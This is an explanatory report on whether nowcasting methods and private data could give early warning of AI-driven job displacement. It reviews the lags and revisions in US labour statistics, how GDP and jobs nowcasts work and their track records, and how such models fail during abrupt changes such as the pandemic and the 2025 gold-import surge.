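# Can nowcasting give early warning of rapid AI-driven automation?

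## What would an early warning have to detect, and how late are official statistics?

Nowcasting estimates the present state of the economy from data that arrive before the official figures. It exists because official statistics come late. A government's first count of a month's jobs appears the following month, and the definitive count can take another year. Central banks and investors mostly use nowcasts to follow output and inflation. A newer question is whether the same methods could reveal a sharp rise in the replacement of human work by AI before official statistics do. How urgent that is depends on how fast such a rise could come, which economists disagree about. *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that some economists foresee little change in employment soon, while others, along with several leading AI companies,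 warn that large effects could arrive within one to five years. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and the official series below are all American.

A nowcast estimates a current or very recent quantity, such as this month's unemployment rate, before its official publication, while a forecast estimates a future one. An early warning signals that a harmful change has begun or is about to begin, soon enough for someone to act on it. A nowcast can be accurate and still fail to give a warning. In November 2026, U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November* (Rosenberg, 2026) attributes the fall to the labour force shrinking by about 178,000, since people who stop looking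 for work no longer count as unemployed. A perfect nowcast of the unemployment rate would therefore have suggested a healthier labour market in a month when hiring stalled.

### From capability to the statistics

Displacement is the harm that an early warning would have to detect. It is the loss of jobs or hiring that results from substitution, which is AI doing work that employers used to pay people to do. Augmentation is AI helping a person who still does the work. Substitution and augmentation can be hard to tell apart. If an AI assistant lets one accountant do the work of two, it augments that accountant but also substitutes for a second one the firm would otherwise have hired. Substitution does not always lead to displacement, because a firm with lower costs may cut its prices, win more customers and keep all its staff.

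Automation would show up in official statistics through a chain of events. AI systems become able to do a task, and firms start using them for it. Firms then need fewer people for that work, so they hire less, and some lay off staff. Unemployment rises if the people affected cannot find other work. If output holds up while hours worked fall, output per hour (productivity) rises, and some of the income that firms used to pay as wages goes to the owners of capital instead. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence*, the summary of a January 2025 working session, lists employment, wages, productivity, prices and profits as the quantities AI is likely to affect.

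This order is a tendency, and firms can break it, for instance by laying people off in anticipation of software that does not work yet. But hiring will probably weaken before layoffs rise, because an employer who wants a smaller staff can often just stop replacing the people who leave. In July 2026 American workers quit 3.1 million jobs, while employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). When a firm shrinks by not replacing people, nobody is laid off, so nobody files for benefits. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) concludes that no single source can reliably identify when this happens.

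Official coverage of the earlier links is thin too. Beech notes that the Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but that nobody has linked the answers to records of workers' jobs and pay. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing for Congress, tracing the effects of AI requires measuring how firms adopt it, how adoption changes what workers do, and how employment changes by occupation. Official figures are slowest for employment by occupation.

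### Six official series

The monthly US jobs report draws on two surveys. The Census Bureau interviews a sample of households for the Current Population Survey (CPS), which provides the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the main federal producer of labour data, asks employers how many people are on their payrolls. BLS also runs the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), the yearly Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), and the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which compiles the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance. The Department of Labor separately publishes a weekly count of unemployment benefit claims.

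The sample sizes in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The information on the jobs report's timing and revision comes from *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The JOLTS revisions come from the BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey December 2025* and a BLS notice on its annual update. The six-month lag for OEWS is Beech's estimate.

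| Series | What it measures | How often | How late | Revision or smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPS (about 60,000 households) | Unemployment; employment by age, industry and occupation | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the survey week | Yearly update of the population estimates behind it |
| Payroll survey (about 121,000 businesses and agencies) | Jobs, hours and pay by industry | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the mid-month pay period | Two monthly revisions, then a yearly benchmark: −0.4% for March 2024, −0.5% for March 2025 |
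| JOLTS (about 21,000 businesses) | Openings, hires, quits and layoffs by broad industry | Monthly | About a month after the month ends | Monthly and yearly: −218,000 openings for November 2025; +3.7% layoffs for January 2025 |
| Unemployment claims | People who file for benefits | Weekly | Within about two weeks of a filing | Correction a week later |
| QCEW (about 12 million establishments) | Jobs and wages for about 95% of nonfarm employment, by industry and county | Quarterly | Five months after the quarter | Supplies the benchmark for the payroll survey |
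| OEWS (two panels a year of about 187,000 establishments) | Jobs and wages by occupation | Yearly | About six months | Each estimate pools three years of answers |

The faster series have less detail. The payroll survey and the QCEW classify people by what their employer produces, so a customer-service agent at a bank counts under finance. A fall in the number of such agents across the economy could be spread over dozens of industries and go unnoticed. The CPS records occupations every month, but Beech points out that its sample makes it difficult to follow a group as narrow as computer programmers.

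Unemployment insurance claims are the fastest official source, but they leave out many of the people whom AI might affect first. Independent contractors usually cannot claim, and neither can people without a recent job, including most graduates looking for their first job. Many people who qualify never apply. Most unemployed people did not apply in 2022, according to the BLS estimate that Beech cites.

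Official job figures can keep changing for more than a year after they are first published. BLS first reported that employers had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023. It changed the figure to 157,000 a month later and to 236,000 the month after that, then to 184,000 in February 2024 and 148,000 in February 2025. GAO chose July 2023 as an example because its monthly revision was close to the average for the year. Much of the early revision comes from late survey responses. In 2024, roughly a third of the responses BLS had by the third release had arrived too late for the first. The yearly benchmark also corrects errors in BLS's estimate of how many jobs the opening and closing of businesses adds or removes. BLS makes this estimate with a model, which has relied on historical data, because new firms take time to enter the sample. The model works in stable conditions but can produce larger errors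 when conditions change suddenly, as they did in the recession of 2007 to 2009 and would in a burst of automation.

### If firms began replacing workers in January

Suppose that on Monday 5 January 2026 American firms began replacing office staff with AI, partly through layoffs and partly by leaving vacancies unfilled. The first official sign would be in the weekly unemployment claims. People who lost their jobs that week and filed immediately would be counted around the middle of January. The claims would not show the unfilled vacancies.

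The January jobs report, published in February, uses two surveys. The CPS covers the week that includes 12 January, and the employer survey covers the pay period that includes that date. Somebody dismissed on 20 January therefore still counted as employed in January, and would first be missing from the February figures, which BLS published on 6 March. One expert GAO interviewed recalled a similar delay in 2020, when the business closures of March did not fully appear until the jobs report of May.

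JOLTS figures for January followed on 13 March. They are the first to show hiring directly, though only by broad industry. In the same release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimate of December's layoffs by 96,000, to 1.7 million. A revision of that size could have hidden a smaller wave of layoffs caused by automation.

BLS made its last monthly revision to January payrolls in April. The first-quarter QCEW, which would show January's jobs by industry and county, was due around the end of August, five months after the quarter ended. The benchmark revision that corrects the January payroll figure is due in February 2027.

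None of these would establish which occupations had shrunk, which requires the OEWS. The Congressional Research Service says the survey can measure changes in an occupation only over three-year periods, because each estimate pools three years of answers. The first such period to fall entirely after the start of our imagined wave ends in January 2029. With Beech's six months added, the clean comparison would arrive in the middle of 2029, three and a half years after the wave began. Earlier editions would show the change in diluted form, since each half-yearly panel makes up about a sixth of the pool.

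### Fewer answers and fewer staff

These lags hold only when data collection goes to plan, and the federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 disrupted it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that there are no CPS estimates for October 2025 and that nobody collected the data afterwards. There are no estimates for the fourth quarter either. September's figures came out on 20 November instead of 3 October. When interviewing resumed, 64.0% of households responded, a record low. The change in the unemployment rate needed for statistical significance rose from 0.21 percentage points in September to 0.26, partly because the comparison had to span two months.

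The Bureau of Labor Statistics arranged to publish October's payroll figures with November's, but the household survey has a permanent gap. Of the six series, it is the only monthly one that records occupations. Households answer for four months, pause for eight and return for four more, which lets researchers follow the same people from work into unemployment. *A Missing Piece*, an article on the shutdown, describes the gaps that the missing month leaves in those histories.

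The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes state figures on hiring and layoffs once a year instead of monthly, so they arrive later. Its *Upcoming Change to the JOLTS State Estimates* announced that the monthly state release would end in February 2026, and its *State Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), published on 22 July, was the first annual release. Each annual release contains the monthly estimates for the previous calendar year. If firms in one state had begun replacing workers in January 2026, the state's hiring and layoff figures for that month would come out around July 2027.

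BLS funding rose slightly in nominal terms, from $704.0 million in fiscal year 2025 to $708.5 million in 2026. The cut to $668.0 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics budget document is a request for 2027. So far, the agency has lost staff and purchasing power. Staffing fell from 2,019 full-time equivalents to 1,773 in a year. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, put the fall in headcount at 20.5% between fiscal year 2024 and July 2026, although the agency has started hiring again. The American Statistical Association calculates that the 2025 budget bought 14.2% less than the 2009 budget. BLS also plans to publish fewer detailed national series from the payroll survey, with its target falling from 22,900 in 2025 to 20,700 in 2027.

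Falling response rates are an older and probably more stubborn problem. GAO reports that between 2015 and 2025 the share of households answering the CPS fell from 87% to 69%, and the share of employers answering the payroll survey fell from 62% to 42%. Studies of the household survey have found that this caused little bias in the unemployment rate, but they do not extend past 2021. The estimates have also become less precise. BLS used to require that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate be statistically significant, but it now requires this only of a change of 0.3 points. Senator Kelly's office (2026) asked in a letter for $10 million to enlarge the CPS sample and $20 million to modernise the survey, arguing that federal data systems cannot capture AI's effects in real time.

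### Four tests for an indicator

Any faster indicator has to improve on this calendar. The obvious test is its lead time, which is the time between its signal and the moment official statistics show the same change. Lead time depends on which official figure is used. A signal on 20 January 2026 would have come a few weeks before the first payroll estimate and about a year before the benchmark. The choice of figure also affects whether a signal looks like a mistake. The official count of jobs for March 2025 was 0.5% too high until February 2026, so anyone who had correctly inferred a weaker labour market from other data would have seemed, for most of a year, to have raised a false alarm.

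Noise is movement in an indicator unrelated to the change one is looking for. The payroll survey's estimate of monthly job growth has a margin of error of about 130,000 at 90% confidence, so displacement of 50,000 jobs in a month would not stand out. Private data can have larger samples and still be noisy if the company collecting the data gains and loses customers.

A fast and precise indicator may still fail on attribution if it cannot separate AI from other causes, such as high interest rates or earlier over-hiring. Asking employers is not enough to solve this problem. From 2004 to 2011, BLS asked firms that carried out mass layoffs for the reason, and the firms attributed about 11,000 lost jobs a year to the movement of work abroad. The Congressional Research Service compares those answers with later research that associated imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing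 jobs a year. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but a firm that loses customers to a rival with cheaper foreign suppliers will report weak sales as the reason for its layoffs. A firm that loses customers to a rival with better AI would presumably do the same.

The remaining test is how hard the data are to manipulate. Employers may blame AI for layoffs that have more ordinary causes in order to look innovative, or they may play down its role to avoid opposition from staff or a tax on automation. AI companies choose which usage data to release, and governments can pressure statistical agencies. Company announcements and voluntary surveys are the easiest to manipulate. The tax records behind the QCEW are much harder to distort because nearly all employers must file them by law, but they take five months to arrive and do not record why a job disappeared.

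## How do nowcasts work, and how accurate are they in ordinary times?

A nowcast estimates an official figure from data that come out sooner, using the past relation between the two. For example, construction spending and business investment in buildings have moved together for forty years, so economists can use the monthly construction figures to estimate that investment fairly well before the government publishes it. Economists have a long record of nowcasting gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Two regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publish well-documented GDP nowcasts. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow predicts the parts of GDP separately and adds them up, while the New York Fed's Staff Nowcast estimates a common movement in 35 economic series. The track records below are all American, and GDP growth rates are annualised, meaning they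 show how much GDP would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

### Bridge equations

GDPNow predicts 13 components of GDP and combines them much as the official statisticians do, according to the Atlanta Fed's *What Is GDPNow?*. For most components it uses a bridge equation, which predicts a quarterly official figure from monthly data on the same activity:

ŷ = α + βx

Here ŷ is the component's predicted growth over the quarter, and x is the growth of the monthly source data over the same quarter. The constants α and β come from a regression on past quarters. If the source data tracked the component perfectly, α would be 0 and β would be 1.

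Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*, works through the equation for business investment in structures such as offices and factories, leaving out mines and wells. The source data are monthly figures for private non-residential construction spending, adjusted for prices. From 1985 to mid-2025 the two growth rates had a correlation of 0.97, and the fitted equation is

ŷ = 0.95 + 0.97x

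If construction spending fell at a 5% rate, the equation would predict a 3.9% fall in investment (0.95 − 4.85 = −3.9). In early October 2025, the estimate for the third quarter was that construction spending had fallen at a 6.8% rate, so the equation predicted a 5.6% fall in investment.

That estimate of x was partly a prediction. The exact definition is x = 400 × ln(S₃/S₂), where S₃ is total spending from July to September and S₂ is total spending from April to June. Multiplying by 400 turns the quarterly change in logarithms into an annual percentage. In early October only July's spending was available, so GDPNow had to predict spending for August and September.

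Because monthly data are scarce early in a quarter, GDPNow also predicts most components with a Bayesian vector autoregression, which uses the past values of all the components and keeps the estimates close to a simple starting assumption. It then takes a weighted average of the two predictions. As monthly data came in, the weight on the bridge equations in the prediction for structures rose from 0.21 at the end of July 2025 to 0.88 by 3 October. With mines and wells included, the bridge equations then predicted growth of −6.3% and the autoregression −1.7%, for a combined −5.8%. Structures make up only 2.9% of GDP, so their predicted decline subtracted about 0.17 percentage points from GDP growth, which GDPNow put at 3.8%.

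Some components have much poorer source data. Higgins rates the match as low for intellectual property products, a category that includes software and research. GDPNow uses the payrolls of related industries as its monthly data for this category.

### Dynamic factor models

A dynamic factor model can fill in missing months because economic series tend to rise and fall together. It treats each series as the sum of a response to an unobserved factor, roughly the momentum of the whole economy, and noise of its own. With one factor there are two equations:

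yᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + uₜ

The first equation describes series i, such as growth in retail sales, in month t. Its value yᵢₜ is the sum of a long-run average μᵢ, the factor fₜ times a loading λᵢ, and a term eᵢₜ for movements specific to that series. The loading measures how strongly the series responds to the factor. In the second equation, this month's factor is a fraction φ of last month's plus a new shock uₜ.

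The Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking something that nobody can observe directly, updates the factor whenever a release arrives. Suppose the current estimate of the factor is f̂. The model then already implies a prediction for the next release, ŷᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢf̂. Forecasters call the difference between the published figure and this prediction the "news", and the filter moves the factor in proportion to it:

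new f̂ = old f̂ + Kᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ), where Kᵢ = λᵢP / (λᵢ²P + Rᵢ)

P is the variance of the error in the old estimate, and Rᵢ is the variance of the series' noise. With made-up values of λᵢ = 1, P = 1 and Rᵢ = 3, Kᵢ is a quarter, so a figure 2 points above its prediction raises the factor by half a point. For a less noisy series with Rᵢ = 1, the same surprise would raise it by a full point. P shrinks after each release because the estimate has become more certain. The model then uses GDP's loading to turn the new factor estimate into a new prediction for GDP. The filter skips any series that has not come out yet, so it works well even though official figures come out on different dates.

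*The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version with five factors. Every series responds to a global factor, and groups of series also respond to factors for survey answers, the labour market, prices, or the pandemic months of 2020. The model's last nowcast for the first quarter of 2023 was growth of 1.9%. That was 0.8 percentage points above the first official estimate of 1.1%, and 0.1 points below the 2.0% to which the government later raised it.

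GDPNow uses a factor only to fill in monthly data that have not yet been published. In the structures example, the factor for September 2025 was −0.31 and its coefficient in the equation for construction spending was 10.62, so the factor lowered predicted growth for the month by about 3.3 points.

The same data release can push the two types of nowcast in opposite directions. When trade figures in early September 2025 showed a surge in imports, the New York Fed's nowcast rose a little, because imports usually grow when the economy does. GDPNow follows GDP accounting, which subtracts imports from spending, so its estimate of trade's contribution to growth fell from 0.69 percentage points to 0.24.

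### The record for GDP

*An Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during the Pandemic* (Higgins and McTier, 2022) reports that in the five and a half years before the pandemic, GDPNow's last nowcast missed the first official estimate by about 0.5 percentage points on average, as did the Wall Street Journal's survey of professional forecasters. Errors were much larger after the pandemic began. For comparison, quarterly growth had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between 2000 and 2019. An error of half a point is therefore small compared with the drop in growth during a recession, but large compared with the difference between one ordinary quarter and the next.

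The survey comes out about two weeks before the official estimate, so GDPNow's last nowcast uses later data. When the Atlanta Fed compared forecasts from matching dates for 2011 to 2016, it found average errors of 0.56 points for GDPNow and 0.60 for the survey. GDPNow was also more accurate than all but six of the 49 individual forecasters, which is a good result for a model run without judgemental adjustments. Still, the Atlanta Fed sees no compelling evidence in GDPNow's record up to 2022 that the model is more accurate than professional forecasters.

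For an early warning, the lowest readings matter more than the average error. GDPNow's growth estimate was below 0.5% in five of the 19 quarters from 2011 to 2016, while the survey's consensus was at least 1.3% each time. The economy was expanding throughout, so anyone who had treated a nowcast below 0.5% as the start of a recession would have raised five false alarms.

Nowcasts generally improve as the official release approaches. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what their model would have produced from 2006 to 2019, and found a mean squared error of 2.2 two months before the release, 1.5 one month before and 1.3 on the last day. The square roots, roughly 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1 points, give a sense of the typical miss. They are not comparable with GDPNow's 0.5, because squaring gives large misses more weight and the period includes the recession of 2007 to 2009. Most of the improvement came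 in the first of the two months, so waiting for the last few data releases would have added little accuracy. The last-day error was larger, at 2.1, when Almuzara and colleagues measured it against the government's third estimate, which comes out two months after the first and uses fuller data.

A model can have a good average record and still add little in most quarters. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares an earlier version of the New York Fed's model with a forecast that growth will equal its historical average. The data cover 65 quarters of expansion and nine of recession between 2002 and mid-2020. During expansions, the model's mean squared error was 72% higher than that of the historical-average forecast 20 weeks before the official release, 28% higher at 10 weeks, and about equal in the release week. During recessions, the model's error was about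 90% lower.

This is encouraging in one respect, since a warning system only has to work when something is going wrong. But a recession is an easy case for a factor model, because spending, production, hiring and confidence all fall within a few months of each other. AI could displace a large share of workers in a few office occupations without moving most of the 35 series.

### Nowcasts of jobs and unemployment

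The best-known early count of American jobs comes from ADP, a company that processes the pay of about 26 million people, a fifth of the private workforce. Its monthly report usually appears only a day or two before the official one, although ADP now also releases weekly data. Pew Research Center's *How ADP employment data compares with official BLS jobs reports* reports an R² of 0.98 between the levels of private employment in the two series, where 1 would mean that one series completely predicts the other. This is weak evidence that ADP's data can give early warning, because any two series that grow for fifteen years will match closely, and an early warning depends on the change from month to month.

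The match is much looser for monthly changes. According to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, which covers 2022 to 2025, ADP's monthly changes had a correlation of 0.80 with the official ones. They came within 25% of the official change in 45.8% of months, and within 10% in 16.7%. In October 2024, ADP reported 221,000 new jobs, while the official series showed a loss of 1,000. Revelio Labs, which estimates employment from online professional profiles, did worse. Its monthly changes had a correlation of 0.69 with the official ones and came within 25% of them in 22.9% of months.

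ADP had the direction right in 89.6% of months, but this is also weak evidence of accuracy. In the official figures that Pew compiled, private employment fell in only two of the 44 months from January 2022 to August 2025, so someone who predicted growth every month would have been right about 95% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from the official survey's own sampling error. *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources* (Cajner, Crane and colleagues, 2019) treated true job growth as an unobserved quantity that both sources measure with error. Its best estimate gave the official survey and the ADP data about equal weight. In June 2025, for example, ADP reported a loss of 33,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 99,000, and Econbrowser's *ADP Below Consensus* cautioned that the series is not particularly helpful for predicting the official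 one. By that autumn, the revised official series also showed a loss for June, of 27,000 jobs.

Estimating unemployment requires a different method, because payroll records don't include people who are out of work. The Chicago Fed's model tracks the flows of people into and out of unemployment. Let s be the share of employed people who leave work each month and f the share of unemployed people who find a job or stop looking. The Chicago Fed's *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025) explains that if both stay constant, unemployment settles at the rate s/(s + f). With illustrative values of 1.5% for s and 33.5% for f, the rate is 4.3%. If f drops to 30% because firms hire less, the rate rises to 4.8%, even with no increase in layoffs.

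*The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) attributes almost 80% of the rise in this implied rate since early 2023 to a lower job-finding rate. Job finding would fall if firms stopped replacing people who left, but high interest rates or weak demand would also lower it.

The model estimates both flows from 13 series, including weekly benefit claims, Google searches about unemployment, online job advertisements and consumer surveys. It weights the series by how closely they have moved with the flows in the household survey, then uses the change in the implied rate to forecast the official rate. The bank publishes a first version 7 to 10 days before the jobs report and a final version a day or two before. The table gives the average absolute errors that Brave and colleagues calculated for January 2018 to March 2026, excluding the last quarter of 2025.

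| Forecast of the unemployment rate | Average error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Chicago Fed model, using revised data | 0.14 |
| The same, using data as first published where available | 0.15 |
| The same, using revised data but without the forecasters' consensus as an input | 0.18 |
| The same, also without benefit claims and JOLTS | 0.27 |
| Consensus of professional forecasters | 0.23 |
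| No change from the previous month | 0.30 |

Most of the model's advantage comes from the pandemic, when unemployment moved by several percentage points in a month. In more normal conditions, it was about as accurate as the consensus or an assumption of no change. The table also shows that without official data on benefit claims and the JOLTS figures on hiring and layoffs, the model was less accurate than the consensus, even though it still had the Google searches, job advertisements and consumer surveys.

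### When the official releases stopped

The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 was a test of private data on their own. For September, ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs and Revelio a gain of 60,000, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*. For October, Quartz reported the reverse, with a gain of 42,000 from ADP and a loss of 9,100 from Revelio. With no official release, nobody could tell which series was closer to the truth.

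The official payroll figures later showed that private employers had added 1,000 jobs in October. In three of the last six months of 2025, ADP reported job losses while the official series showed gains. The official figures may still be revised, as June's were, but as they stand, a warning triggered by any fall in ADP's count would have been a false alarm in all three months.

The Chicago Fed started publishing its unemployment forecast on 23 September 2025, a week before the shutdown began. It put the rate at 4.46% for October and 4.44% for November, after adjusting for the missing official release, according to investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025). The estimates look plausible, but nobody can check the October one because that month has no official rate. Brave and colleagues left the whole quarter out of their evaluation, so the model's published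 accuracy describes months when official data arrived more or less normally.

A longer gap in official data would also have made private estimates less accurate, because many of them rely on those data for weighting and checking. ADP, for example, adjusts its job counts each year to match the tax records in the QCEW.

### No official series for substitution

Economists fitted each of these models to an official series and can score it against later releases. For the structures equation, they had 162 quarters of published investment figures. No official series counts the hours of work that AI has taken over or the jobs that disappeared as a result. Without one, economists can't estimate an α or a λ for substitution, or check a nowcast of it against later releases.

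Nowcasting a stand-in target, such as unemployment among customer-service agents, would solve part of the problem, because forecasters could later check the result against the CPS. The survey's small samples would make the check imprecise, and the nowcast would not separate AI from other causes of job loss.

Nowcasts also rely on past relations between series continuing to hold, and replacing workers with AI could break some of them. GDPNow, for example, uses payrolls to predict investment in software. If software firms used AI to write more code with fewer programmers, their payrolls would fall while investment rose, but the bridge equation would predict a decline in investment.

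Factor models have a similar weakness. In past recessions output and employment fell together, so a model fitted to those years will normally lower its output estimate when payrolls fall. If AI let firms produce more with fewer people, weak payroll figures would pull the GDP nowcast down even as output grew. The model would assign much of the mismatch to eᵢₜ, the noise specific to each series. Anyone looking for signs of AI replacing workers should therefore watch those residuals as well as the nowcast, especially for payrolls that keep coming in lower than output would imply.

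## What happens to nowcasts when the economy changes abruptly?

Economists estimate the constants in a nowcasting model from past data. A regime change, or structural break, is a lasting change in how economic quantities move or relate to one another, and it makes some of those constants wrong. A brief disturbance can also cause errors in nowcasts, sometimes long after it ends. In the factor model's equation, yᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ, different kinds of change affect different terms. The table gives a US example of each, though real events usually combine several.

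| Type of change | What happens in the equation | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jump in volatility | Shocks to fₜ or eᵢₜ become much larger | The pandemic, from 2020 |
| Shift in level | The average μᵢ moves | The Sahm recession rule, 2024 |
| Changed relation | The loading λᵢ changes size or sign | Google Flu Trends, 2009 to 2013 |
| Changed measurement | yᵢₜ stops measuring what it used to | Gold and medicine imports, 2025 |

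### The pandemic

American payrolls fell by about 15% between March and April 2020. *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* (Carriero, Clark and colleagues, 2021) puts this at nearly 16 times the largest previous monthly fall. From the start of the pandemic to early 2022, GDPNow's final nowcasts missed the first official estimates by 1.9 percentage points on average, up from about 0.5, according to Higgins and McTier. Professional forecasters in the Wall Street Journal's survey could use their judgement, but their average error still rose to 1.7 points.

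GDPNow could not respond to news of the pandemic until the effects appeared in data releases, according to TABE's webinar slides *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021). The pandemic also made normally steady parts of the economy volatile. Household spending on services, which makes up 45% of GDP, had been one of the smallest sources of error in GDPNow and became one of the largest.

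The extreme months also made later nowcasts less accurate. Swings in state and local government spending in mid-2020 distorted GDPNow's forecasts of that spending. When a new survey of manufacturers came out, the model updated its factor and used it to revise these forecasts. As a result, some of the survey's releases in 2021 and early 2022 made GDPNow less accurate, when new data should have improved it. The Atlanta Fed introduced a corrected model in 2022, about two years after the shock.

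The New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021 and relaunched it with a redesigned model on 8 September 2023 (New York Fed, 2023). Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model would have produced in 2020. Its nowcast for the second quarter fell from 1.4% to −2.2% on 3 April and reached −16.4% two weeks later. When April's job figures arrived in early May, it dropped to −143.1%, which is impossible because output cannot fall by more than 100%. The last nowcast was −36.6%, and the first official estimate was −32.9%.

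This would have been a useful warning of a recession despite the absurd figure in May, because the nowcast was deeply negative three months before the official release on 30 July. But the reconstruction benefits from hindsight. The researchers knew there had been a pandemic, so they added a factor to the redesigned model that is active only from March to September 2020. The model's probability bands were also far too narrow. At the end of the quarter, the 68% band was 2.8 points wide, while the nowcast was 3.7 points from the official estimate.

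Even with these repairs, the model did poorly during the recovery. Its typical miss grew from about 1.1 points before the pandemic to 2.8 from late 2020 to early 2023 (final mean squared errors of 1.3 and 7.7). For the first quarter of 2022, the government's first estimate was −1.4%, while the reconstructed nowcast was 4.1%, GDPNow's was 0.4% and professional forecasters expected about 1%. GDPNow's error came mostly from trade, and its forecast for sales to private domestic buyers was only 0.3 points too low.

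GDPNow's accuracy later improved but did not fully recover. Higgins (2025), in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*, calculates an average final error of 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025, compared with 0.51 from 2014 to 2019. The model's lead time declined more than its final accuracy. Since 2021, its nowcasts 20 days before the official release have been about as accurate as its nowcasts 80 days before the release used to be.

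### Gold, medicines and a shutdown

In the first quarter of 2025, GDPNow made its largest final error since 2020, and gold imports caused about half of it. *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025) reports that American imports of gold bars rose from $2.08 billion in November 2024 to $28.69 billion in January 2025. Much of this gold had probably come from vaults in London. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, adjusts its import figures for gold because moving gold between vaults is not consumption. GDPNow made no such adjustment and subtracted the gold from growth like any other import.

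The surge in gold imports was easy to miss because the Census Bureau's trade report classifies these bars as finished metal shapes, and its series for gold imports stayed below $4 billion a month. Swiss customs data, which often come out a week or more before the first American trade figures, showed $17.2 billion of gold exports to the United States in January, up from less than $400 million a year earlier. An analyst who knew to check the Swiss data could have found the explanation, but GDPNow does not use them.

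The Atlanta Fed began publishing a gold-adjusted version on 6 March, after the distortion had appeared. According to its *GDPNow* page, the bank does not change the model's code while it is nowcasting a quarter, so the unadjusted version remained the standard one until the end of April. This rule stops staff from adjusting the model to get a result they prefer, but it can also leave a known fault in place for weeks. The final standard nowcast was −2.7% and the final adjusted one was −1.5%, while the official estimate was −0.3%.

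Medicines account for much of the remaining error. Goods that companies import and store should leave GDP unchanged, because they add as much to inventories as they subtract from net exports. Imports of medicines surged in March 2025, but the Census Bureau's data showed inventories at wholesalers of non-durable goods rising by only $0.4 billion. BEA made a judgemental adjustment and recorded $17.4 billion. GDPNow had predicted that inventories would add 0.30 percentage points to growth, but BEA estimated that they added 2.25. BEA's adjustment accounted for between 0.8 and 1.2 points of growth, according to Higgins's calculations and a Wall Street Journal estimate he cites.

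The adjustment caused a second error three months later. The Census Bureau's and BEA's inventory figures normally match so closely that GDPNow uses revisions in one to predict revisions in the other. That relation no longer held in June, when the model predicted that BEA would put first-quarter inventory growth at $97 billion and BEA published $160 billion, as Higgins shows. Inventories add to GDP growth only when firms build up stocks faster than in the previous quarter, so the higher first-quarter figure lowered the second-quarter nowcast by about 1.1 points. Higgins, who could see why the two sources disagreed, had warned in May that such a drop could come on 27 June.

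The federal shutdown caused another large miss, for the fourth quarter of 2025. On 8 January 2026, new trade data raised GDPNow's estimate of growth that quarter from 2.9% to 5.4% (Atlanta Fed, 2026). The shutdown had delayed many other releases, and an economist at Pantheon Macroeconomics called the estimate "highly questionable" (investingLive, 2026). The final nowcast was 3.0%, but the official figure was 1.4%, below every forecast in a Reuters survey (investingLive, 2026).

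Axios' *GDP silver lining* (2026) reports that federal spending took 1.15 points off growth, yet in mid-January GDPNow still estimated that government spending was adding about 0.3 points. Official accounting makes this kind of loss hard to see in spending data. Federal employees continued to accrue pay during the shutdown, so the pay figures did not fall with real output. BEA recorded the missing work as a temporary rise in the price of government labour, as Haver Analytics explains.

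### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness. It was a nowcast of reports from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. To build it, Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 CDC data points and kept the best matches. With so many terms and so few data points, some will match by chance or because they follow the seasons. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is popular in the months when flu spreads.

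The first version of Google Flu Trends worked as long as flu arrived in winter. Swine flu spread in the spring of 2009, and the model missed the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google built a new model that September, using data from the start of the pandemic.

The new version later failed in the opposite direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. At one point in early 2013, its estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. A likely reason is that Google changed its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase searches about flu without any increase in flu, which would make the old loading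 wrong.

By then, a simple projection from two-week-old CDC reports was more accurate than Google's estimate, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points compared with 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data still contained useful information when regularly calibrated against official data.

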